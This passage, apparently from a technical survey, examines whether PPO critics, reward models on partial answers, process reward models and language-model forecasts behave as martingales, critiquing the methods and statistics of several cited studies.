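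These measures don't test whether a critic's estimates change when an answer goes right or wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They stopped 64 of a language model's answers to mathematics problems at 19 points each and had the model generate 128 to 256 continuations from every point. The share of correct continuations estimates the true value, with a standard error of at most about three percentage points. This share often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly moved, and sometimes the critic's estimate moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

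A critic whose estimate stays at the problem's overall success rate until the answer is complete would pass many of the tests in earlier sections, as would a forecaster who always answers 50%. The critic's estimates show no drift and the right amount of movement, and may even have high explained variance over a mixture of easy and hard problems. Li and colleagues found that during training the critic got better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones, while its estimates varied less within each answer. To detect this fault, the tester needs a $Z_t$ that the critic's estimates don't take into account. If the model succeeds in 80% of continuations from a group of states and the critic's estimate is 50%, the remaining TD errors will sum to +0.3 on average.

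Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first starts from the training loss. Every token in an answer has the same target, its final reward $R$, so for an answer of $T$ tokens with estimates $v_t$ and mean estimate $\bar v$,

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. This penalty can't be the whole cause, because the true values still minimise the average loss over all possible answers. In the A–B–C example, their average loss is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for a critic that always outputs 1/2. The penalty can matter only because training is finite and imperfect. The second explanation is that neighbouring tokens share almost all their text, so training on them moves the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction and pulls the estimates together.

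Their remedy trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. The critic's mean squared error at those three points fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the language model with 4 billion parameters, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the one with 8 billion. Choosing three points at random gave the smaller model a score of 36.6%, no better than ordinary PPO. Random points reduce the penalty on variation just as much, so the spacing between points probably matters more than the reduced penalty.

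Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. *TPPO* (2026), which checks its critic in the same way, notes that this method can miss changes between the chosen points and that a finite number of continuations adds noise. If the true value stays at 50%, two estimates from 256 continuations each will typically differ by about four percentage points. As with noisy forecasts, a second, independent set of continuations at each point lets the tester remove the movement caused by this noise.

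## Testing reward models on partial answers

Developers usually train a reward model to judge finished answers, unlike a critic, which they train to predict one policy's rewards. But they often use the reward model to score unfinished answers as well, for example to discard weak drafts early or steer a language model as it writes. Whether these partial scores should form a martingale depends on what they represent.

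### Three meanings of a partial score

Suppose a language model solves a problem in five steps. At each step, it has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and it never recovers from one.

| Steps completed without a mistake | Probability that the final answer will be correct | Probability that no step so far is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 100% |
| 1 | 66% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | 81% | 100% |
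| 4 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an answer has five steps, each with a 10% chance of introducing a mistake, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The probability of a correct final answer is a martingale. It starts at 59%, and after the first step it is 65.6% with probability 0.9 and zero with probability 0.1, which still averages 59%. The probability that no step so far is wrong is not a martingale, because it can never rise. Averaged over all attempts, it drops from 100% to 90% after one step and to 59% by the end, so a tester would find a large drift even in scores that estimated it perfectly.

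A partial score can also describe the quality of the text so far, such as its clarity, in which case neither rule applies. A reader who gives the first page of an essay 5 out of 10 may expect the whole essay to deserve an 8 without having any reason to raise the first page's mark.

The name "process reward model" is used for more than one of these meanings. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves it for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and uses "value model" for those that predict eventual success. Their scores can differ widely. A solution with an error may still have a 70% chance of success if the language model often corrects itself, and a flawless start on a very hard problem may have a 5% chance. Step correctness also becomes ambiguous after the first error, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes,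 because a later step can follow correctly from a wrong number.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use one score for both purposes. Their model estimates $h(k)$, the probability that step $k$ makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has. The score after $t$ steps is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big).$$

No factor exceeds 1, so the score can never rise. They also describe it as the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer, but it equals that probability only once the solution is complete. Before then, $S(t)$ doesn't account for possible mistakes in the remaining steps. In the example, it is 100% after two correct steps, while the probability of success is 73%.

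The probability of success also depends on which policy writes the rest. Suppose a score assumes a 5% chance of a mistake per step, but a weaker model with a 10% chance is writing. The score starts at 77%. After one step it is 81% or zero, and its average is 73%, so it drifts down by four points even though it is exactly right for the stronger model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this mismatch from the reward model's own error:

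$$r - q^{\text{weak}} = \big(r - q^{\text{strong}}\big) + \big(q^{\text{strong}} - q^{\text{weak}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $q$ the true probability of success under each policy. On familiar kinds of problem, their reward model's errors centred on zero for the policy that had produced its training labels. When a model with 2 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

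### Ordinary reward models halfway through an answer

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give arbitrary scores to partial answers. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracks scores sentence by sentence and calls them "chaotic and not accurate".

Nikulkov took pairs of answers to the same prompt, read the reward model's score halfway through each answer, and checked how often the preferred answer had the higher score. Seven ordinary reward models were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On complete answers, they were right 84% to 94% of the time.

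Other studies found partial scores more informative. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), scores for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with final scores, but some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts and found that the correlation rose steadily as more of the answer was scored. Differences between prompts may explain part of the conflict with Nikulkov's result. If all answers to some prompts score high and all answers to others score low, partial and final scores will correlate strongly even if the partial scores can't identify the better of two answers to the same prompt.

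A high correlation also doesn't establish martingale consistency, because adding 3 to every partial score or halving every partial score leaves the correlation unchanged. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports strong correlations, but it also reports that longer partial answers get higher scores on average. If scores rise with length within each answer, the increase is predictable and the scores are not martingale consistent.

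One remedy is to train on partial answers, treating each opening of the preferred answer as better than the opening of the same length from the rejected one. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) objects that the data contain only one or a few continuations of each opening, so a good opening with an unlucky ending counts as bad. Averaging over many similar openings could reduce this noise, but the model would then learn how likely an opening is to win a comparison, which differs from the expected score of the finished answer.

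### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds two terms to the standard loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score, they are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

The lookahead term pulls every score towards the final one. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the best $r_k$ is the expected final score given the text so far. The smoothness term pulls each score towards the next. Starting from the end, the best $r_{K-1}$ is the expected $r_K$, the best $r_{K-2}$ is the expected $r_{K-1}$, and so on, which produces a martingale. Critics learn from the same two kinds of target, the actual return and the next estimate.

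The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed number. Without it, training could reduce both terms by moving the final score towards the earlier guesses, and could make both zero by giving every answer the same score. Training would also pull each score towards the midpoint of its neighbours, the same false smoothing that comes from minimising squared TD errors.

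With both terms, accuracy halfway through rose to between 58% and 89%, depending on the model. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. The weights on the terms matter, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Added term | Weight | Accuracy halfway | Accuracy on complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 92.6% |
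| Smoothness | 0.1 | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| Smoothness | 3 | 82.1% | 91.5% |
| Smoothness | 10 | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| Lookahead | 0.01 | 77.9% | 92.7% |
| Lookahead | 0.03 | 80.3% | 92.0% |
| Lookahead | 1 | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.1 and 0.01 | 84.7% | 92.5% |

Large weights make the final score less accurate even with the stop-gradient, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Nikulkov writes that accuracy on complete answers falls faster without the stop-gradient, but the published figures for the lookahead term mostly show the opposite. At a weight of 1, accuracy is 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. The two tables don't support using the stop-gradient, unless their captions are swapped.

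More consistent scores were not always more accurate. Raising the lookahead weight from 0.01 to 1 cut the mean squared gap between intermediate and final scores from 2.13 to 0.23, while both accuracies fell. Nikulkov treats a small gap as the strongest evidence that intermediate scores approximate the expected final score, but the gap depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score divides the mean squared gap by four without changing any ranking. Dividing the gap by the variance of the final scores would make models easier to compare.

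Nikulkov also used the model as a fixed critic in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27% and gave validation scores similar to those of ordinary PPO. This is only weak evidence that the intermediate scores are right, because the experiment used $\lambda = 1$, where a critic's errors don't change the average direction of training.

### Splitting the tests by chosen and rejected answers

Nikulkov then tested whether each score equals the expected final score. If it does, the gap between the final and current scores should average zero, the mean squared gap should shrink as the text grows, and the gap should be uncorrelated with the current score. Nikulkov ran all three tests at each position, separately for answers that raters chose and answers they rejected.

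Early scores were too low for chosen answers and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank towards the end, a pattern Nikulkov calls intuitive. This pattern doesn't show whether the scores are biased, because perfect scores would produce it too. Raters choose an answer after reading all of it, so splitting answers by their choice groups them by how they turned out.

For example, suppose every final score is +1 or −1, and raters choose exactly the answers that end at +1. Halfway through, half the answers are promising, with a 75% chance of ending at +1, and the other half have a 25% chance. The correct halfway scores are then +0.5 and −0.5.

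| Answers | Average halfway score | Average final score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | +0.25 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Rejected | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, when the correct score is zero for every answer, the gaps are +1 and −1. They shrink to ±0.75 halfway through and to zero at the end, as in Nikulkov's results. A valid test would average the gap over chosen and rejected answers together.

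Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in training robots in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* A robot may drop a hammer, try to pick it up and run out of time. Training normally penalises the whole failed run, including the attempts to recover, even though they may have raised the probability of success. Zhao and colleagues stop the penalty partway through the run. They prove that this leaves the average training update unchanged if the stopping rule uses only past events and later actions have no expected effect on the update. But their system chooses the stopping point after viewing the complete run, which can change the average update.

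The split also affects the correlation test. Among the chosen answers in the example, the final score is always +1, so the gap is 1 minus the current score, and its correlation with the current score is −1. The correlation is also −1 among the rejected answers, but it is zero across all answers. In general, the covariance across all answers is the average covariance within the two groups plus a term for the difference between the groups. That term is positive if chosen answers have both higher current scores and larger gaps. For perfect scores the total covariance is zero, so when that term is positive, the average covariance within the groups must be negative.

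Nikulkov found a positive correlation instead, which means that the scores are not extreme enough. Nikulkov likewise concludes that the model does not fully use the text so far and that its scores only approximate conditional expectations. If the correlation was positive in both groups, the split can't explain it and probably makes the fault look smaller than it is. Measuring the size of the fault would require a regression on all answers together.

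The mean squared gap shrank along the answer, but this test is easy to pass. It compares partial scores with the final score, so any sequence of scores that gradually approaches its final value will pass. The gap stayed above zero near the end because the token that ends an answer often changed the score sharply. Nikulkov says this is expected, since until then the answer could still have continued with something right or wrong. But if stopping is likely and would change the score sharply, martingale consistency requires the average change from continuing to be even larger, in the opposite direction. If the language model has a 95% chance of stopping and stopping raises the score by 1, continuing must lower it by 19 on average.

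A tester can check a reward model for martingale consistency without finished answers if the language model's next-token probabilities are available. The current score should equal the average of the scores after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability.

The test must use the scores on their original scale. In one example, Nikulkov applies the logistic function to the scores and loosely interprets the result as the probability that all steps so far are correct. This changes the meaning of the score and breaks the martingale property. If a score of 2 is equally likely to become 4 or 0, its expected revision is zero. The logistic function turns 2 into 88%, but 4 and 0 become 98% and 50%, which average 74%.

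### Learning from the next prediction

Nikulkov compared the method with an earlier one by Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*. They classify texts while reading them, for example by predicting from its first few words whether a film review is positive. The usual approach trains every prediction on the final label. Theirs mixes the label $y$ with the classifier's own later predictions:

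$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\,p_{t+k}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the training target after the first $t$ of the text's $T$ tokens, and $p_{t+k}$ is the prediction $k$ tokens later. When $\lambda = 1$, the target is the label alone. When $\lambda = 0$, it is the next prediction, except at the last token, where it is the label.

Learning from later predictions can reduce noise, because texts with different openings may reach similar points. Maystre and colleagues illustrate this with sequences that pass through several layers of $W$ states each, moving to a random state in the next layer at every step. Direct estimation for a starting state uses only the sequences that began there. The consistent method also uses sequences that began elsewhere and later reached some of the same states, and with enough data its expected squared error is $W$ times smaller.

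They also trained a model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems while a language model was still writing them. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. In another test, the language model started twice as many solutions, wrote ten tokens of each, and finished only the half that the trained model scored higher. This matched the accuracy of ordinary selection and used 23% to 33% fewer tokens.

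This judge's probabilities would still drift in normal use, because its training data contained one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. If the language model solves a problem 90% of the time, the judge should start at 50%, and its estimates will rise by 40 points on average by the time the answer is known. Balancing the data doesn't change how the judge ranks solutions to the same problem, because it multiplies all their odds by the same factor.

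Maystre and colleagues also found that their classifier's successive predictions differed less than those of the usual approach. *TDRM* (2025), which trains a process reward model by TD learning, uses small TD errors as a sign of smoothness. As with critics, though, small changes are not evidence of martingale consistency.

### Process rewards as success probabilities

Many developers label a partial solution by having a language model complete it several times. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does. Only the soft label estimates the probability of success. If that probability is 20% and there are eight continuations, the hard label is 1 with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%.

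The scores of a model that learned hard labels perfectly would also drift downwards. Suppose the true probability is 20% and the next step will change it to either zero or 40%, with equal chance. The hard-label score is 83% now and will become either zero or 98%, for an average of 49%.

Soft labels are right on average but noisy. With 16 continuations and a true probability of 50%, their standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* therefore trains a model on the number of successes to output both a probability and a measure of its reliability. Using both outputs to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard process reward model.

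Developers can also check code by running the finished program. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts noisy labels for partial programs so that a model trained on them better predicts which finished programs pass their tests. This ties the scores more closely to the terminal condition, but doesn't guarantee that each adjusted label is the correct probability.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether existing process reward models give correct success probabilities. They stopped solutions by six language models after each step, sampled continuations from the same model, and compared the share that succeeded with the reward model's score. The scores were usually too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the average calibration error was 11 percentage points on a standard set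 of mathematics problems and 51 points on problems from the AIME, a difficult contest. Retraining the reward model's output layer on sampled success rates reduced these errors to 9 and 7 points.

Part of this overestimation may come from treating a score for the current step as a probability of success. The study's main reward model was a Qwen model whose developers distinguish between the two. A correct first step on a contest problem could merit a score of almost 100% even if the solution has only a 10% chance of success. The reward model also had no information about which language model would continue the solution, so it gave the same text the same score for all six.

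The errors matter if a developer uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. To have probability $C$ of at least one correct solution, the number needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is each solution's chance of success. For $C = 0.99$, that means two solutions if $p$ is 90% but 44 if it is 10%. With the original scores, Park and colleagues' procedure sampled about one solution per problem. The smallest language model then answered 23% of the standard problems correctly, compared with 48% when it always wrote 64 solutions. With corrected scores it reached 46% using 64% of the samples.

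*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses a different correction, which estimates a full distribution for the probability of success. On the AIME problems, it reduced the calibration error for the same 7-billion-parameter model from 77 to 42 points. The paper's uncorrected errors are larger than those Park and colleagues reported for the same reward model and language models, so these figures don't show which correction is better.

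A label-free drift test would detect such optimism only if the scores fell as the solutions went wrong.

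## Language-model forecasts during reasoning and after news

In late 2026 the best AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems forecast less well on conditional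 questions and on progress in AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating.

These scores don't show how a system revises its forecasts. ForecastBench gives competitors in its main tournament a prediction-market price for many questions, and some models copy it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, the best model on their leaderboard in autumn 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026 had beaten the prices by more than chance could explain. If a price is martingale consistent, a copy of it will be too, even if the model understands little about the question. But copying can also make changes in a forecast predictable, because the prices were typically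 ten days old at the deadline and anyone could look up the latest one.

A model's forecast can change because the model has reasoned for longer or because it has read something new. Commercial systems do both at once. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system spent five minutes reasoning and searching, cited 212 sources, and gave a 7% chance that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040. If such a forecast drifted, we couldn't tell whether the reasoning or the searching was responsible, so researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

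### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues studied reasoning without new evidence. They regressed each change in belief on the belief before it:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon.$$

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. It is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. As with the other revision regressions, a martingale has a slope of zero.

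They tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model used two methods, reasoning step by step (chain of thought) and debating a copy of itself. It used each method with no special instructions, with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. That makes 108 settings, with over 100 questions in each.

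| Questions | Chain of thought: average score | Chain of thought: positive scores | Debate: average score | Debate: significant scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

The averages in the table are calculated from the individual published scores. He et al. report chain-of-thought averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper-review average matches the individual scores only if the three negative scores are treated as positive.

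Those three negative scores all came from the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which should have raised the score. The prompt raised it on average in forecasting, but produced the lowest score, −0.149, in paper review. Either the models did not follow the prompt in paper review, or the score measures something other than stubbornness.

The scores are per reasoning step, so small values can add up. If the fitted line crosses zero at 50% and has a slope of 0.037, a belief of 80% rises to 81.1% after one step and about 93% after ten.

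He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The table supports this for forecasting and r/ChangeMyView but not for paper review, where the debate scores were higher. The debate scores are also much less precise. A debate score of −0.093 was not significant, whereas a chain-of-thought score of 0.012 was. A drift in debates as large as the average for chain-of-thought forecasting could therefore have gone undetected.

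DeepSeek R1 showed significantly less entrenchment than the other five models. It was the only one trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, as most leading models now are. He et al. did not study such training systematically, so their averages may not describe the models of late 2026.

### Entrenchment or a cautious first guess

A positive slope doesn't show which of the two beliefs is wrong. Suppose a model's first guesses are 10% closer to 50% than they should be, so that it answers 77% when the evidence supports 80%, and its next step of reasoning corrects this on average. The slope is then 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.11, higher than the average for r/ChangeMyView, even though the reasoning has improved the forecast.

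He and colleagues' best evidence against this reading is that, across the forecasting settings, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. For chain of thought, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below that, and a score of 0.04 to one slightly above it. If reasoning had mainly corrected first guesses that were too close to 50%, we would expect scores further from zero to go with better Brier scores.

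But these models knew little about the answers, and that alone can produce the correlation. When a forecast $p$ carries no information and half of the events happen, its expected Brier score is

$$0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2.$$

Moving from 70% to 80% then worsens the score from 0.29 to 0.34. The same move could improve the score of a forecaster with good evidence. The finding is therefore a reason to distrust weak forecasters when they grow more confident, but it may not apply to strong ones.

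The correlation also comes from settings that share the same few models and questions. He and colleagues controlled for model, prompt, domain and reasoning method, but those controls do not establish the causal link they claim. They could not demonstrate the correlation in paper review, and they attribute this to the randomness of acceptance decisions. They also observed a small tendency for beliefs to move closer to the truth during reasoning, so the first guesses had some error to correct.

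The belief measurements raise a separate problem. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, received the complete list of reasoning steps, with a blank belief field for each, and had to fill in its own probability after every step "as an independent third-party observer". The numbers thus reflect how convincing GPT-4o found the text, which may differ from the reasoning model's own confidence.

The judge's instructions were to use only the current and earlier steps for each rating, but the later steps were in view. Any leak from them would make a perfect reasoner look entrenched. Suppose the true beliefs $b$ are a martingale, and the judge's rating of the earlier belief includes a fraction $w$ of the coming revision $\Delta$. The recorded starting belief is $b + w\Delta$ and the recorded revision is $(1-w)\Delta$, which gives

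$$\text{slope} = \frac{w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}.$$

Suppose $b$ has a variance of 0.04 across questions and revisions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a fifth of each revision leaks into the earlier rating, the slope is 0.04, about the published average for forecasting. If the standard deviation is 5 points instead, the slope is only 0.01, so leakage may not explain the larger scores.

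He and colleagues checked their judge against three other models and two people, whose ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. This shows that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but the other judges did the same task and could have made the same error. Showing the judge only the text up to each step would remove the problem. (Independent noise in the ratings can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes the slope down.)

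During chain-of-thought reasoning, these models' beliefs moved predictably away from the middle, at least as measured by GPT-4o. The evidence that this movement was a mistake is reasonable for forecasting but weak elsewhere.

### Asking the model for its belief

A tester can avoid the judge by asking the model for a probability. He et al. decided against this because models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. But a martingale test is meant to find errors in the model's probabilities, so poor calibration is not a good reason to exclude them. It matters more whether the stated probability reflects the belief the model acts on.

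*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The cases came from three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player hides a secret role, and social-science experiments with unknown results. Each area had 500 cases, and a model answered 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

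Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ they assumed

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{\Pr(a_j = 0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z},$$

so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated $z$ from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a bet.

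A single stated probability was nearly as useful as the full set of answers, capturing over 90% of the predictive performance above chance in the best models. Asking a model directly for a probability is therefore a good way to measure its belief if the model is capable, but a poor way if it is weak.

They also examined how reasoning changes beliefs, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per area, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and gave five independent probabilities after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same facts, depending on how its reasoning goes.

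That variation is compatible with martingale consistency, which requires only that the belief after reasoning, averaged over all possible pieces of reasoning, equal the belief beforehand. Smolin and Wilder did not compare the two, but their design would allow it if they also asked for the probability before the reasoning starts.

The other half of the variation came from differences between answers to the same question after the same text. A tester who takes one reading per belief will pick up all of this noise. Suppose beliefs have a variance of 0.04 across cases, and repeated readings of one belief have a standard deviation of seven points, a variance of about 0.005. By the noise formula from the revision regressions, a perfect reasoner would get a slope of −0.005/0.045, or −0.11, which is three times the size of the average score that He and colleagues found in forecasting and has the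 opposite sign. Repeated readings are easy to get from a language model, so testers have little reason to rely on one.

### Updating on a news story

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, examined how forecasts change after news. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no Metaculus question and a news story. They took new comments under a question as a sign that news had arrived. They then searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the title and headline of the one most similar to the comment.

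Each model forecast the question twice. The first prompt gave the question's opening date, and the second gave the news headline and its date. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast between the same dates. They used the community's forecast as the benchmark instead of the actual outcome because even a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong.

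They tested three small models trained to reason, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the ordinary model from which each was derived. These are the results for stated probabilities:

| Model | Right direction: ordinary version | Right direction: reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama 8B | 22.0% | 33.6% |

Guessing at random among the three possible directions (up, down and no change) would be right a third of the time, so even the best model barely beat chance. The average squared difference between the models' forecasts and the community's also grew after the news. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond far too little to news.

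Part of this poor performance comes from the coarse rating scale. The models stated their probabilities in whole numbers from 1 to 10, but any movement in the community forecast counted as up or down. If the community forecast moves by two percentage points, a model that always agrees with it but rounds to the nearest ten points will change its answer only one time in five.

When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the reasoning version of Llama 8B chose the right direction 49% of the time. Small models are apparently better at judging the direction of a change than at expressing it through two separate probabilities.

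The community is also an imperfect standard. Its members could read everything published between the two dates, while the model saw one headline, so a smaller response than the community's might have been appropriate. But a crowd's average forecast tends to respond too slowly, for the reasons in the oil-price example, so a model that responds less than the community could be underreacting even more.

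Giving the models every earlier headline as well as the latest did not help. Accuracy fell from 35% to 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen 7B and from 34% to 30% for that of Llama 8B. Both became more likely to report a change when the community's forecast had not moved. Even giving the models the community's forecast produced no measurable improvement. These failures are harder to explain by the scale or by missing information.

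EvolveCast compares one revision with another forecaster's, so it does not test martingale consistency. Its data could support such a test, though, because a question can appear with several news stories. The test would have to use the version in which headlines accumulate. In the other version, each prompt drops the previous headline, and a forecaster who forgets earlier news can make predictable revisions without misjudging any news.

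### Evidence over many turns

Artificial tasks remove the doubt about the reference, because the correct estimate is known. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, evidence over many turns of a conversation. In the simplest task, the model saw 100 tosses of a coin one at a time and predicted the next toss after each. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $t$ tosses with $h$ heads is

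$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}.$$

After eight heads in ten tosses, for example, it is 9/12, or 75%. Samanta and colleagues read the model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options "heads" and "tails". They swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first or second.

All the models' estimates tended to move in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models often overshot, approaching 0% or 100% for coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time.

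A revision test could miss this last error, because a model that settles at 95% stops revising. Comparing each forecast with the toss that follows it would reveal the error.

Smaller models also gave visibly different estimates when they received the same tosses in one message instead of one per turn. The evidence was identical, so at least one of the two estimates had to be wrong. Anyone who compares forecasts made in different formats may mistake the effect of the format for a response to news.

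In a second task, a model saw 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better but did not reliably use it to make accurate predictions. Some gap between the models' predictions and the reference calculation was inevitable, because the models received only each type's average ratings, while the calculation used the full distribution.

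The other two tasks used conversations without a known correct probability. In one, models judged who was at fault in a social conflict. Models that talked with the person describing the conflict favoured that person more than models that only read the same evidence. In the other, medical triage, models assessed urgency less accurately when they took part in the conversation. A model's stated belief can therefore depend on its role in the conversation as well as on the evidence.

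### Entrenchment and overreaction in newer models

The models in BayesBench and EvolveCast are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, as they chose experiments in batches and received the results. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated, for each part of the design, the probability that a given option belonged to the best candidate. In a catalyst task, for example, it might estimate the probability that the best catalyst contains a particular metal.

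The study computed the Martingale Score and excess movement, correcting each for measurement noise. Slopes were negative and excess movement was positive at every step, so the models overreacted to the results. Beliefs moved most after the first batch. The pattern held when the prompts hid the chemical names and when they removed the chemistry altogether, so memories of the scientific literature can't be the main cause.

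Noise also produces negative slopes and positive excess movement, so the finding depends on the noise correction being large enough. The study partly addressed this by inferring a second set of beliefs from the experiments the models chose. The two sets had a correlation of 0.76 and showed similar overreaction, so the judge's reading of the text is unlikely to have created the effect. However, a small batch of experiments is itself a noisy indication of belief.

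He and colleagues found the opposite sign, but their models received no new data. Both findings could be right, because a model might grow more confident in its first view as it reasons and still overreact to new data.

*DERELAB* (2026) complicates that explanation because it shows models giving too little weight to new evidence that they did receive. It tests how models revise conclusions when they are given exceptions, as when "Tweety is a bird" suggests that Tweety can fly until we hear that Tweety is a penguin. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models correctly identified that a new fact weakened a conclusion, yet still answered that the conclusion followed.

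The tasks differ in how strong the evidence is. A few noisy experimental results are weak evidence about which of many candidates is best, whereas an explicit exception is decisive. Overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence would match what Augenblick and colleagues found in people. No experiment here varied the strength of the evidence while holding the model and task fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

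### Repeated forecasts of real events

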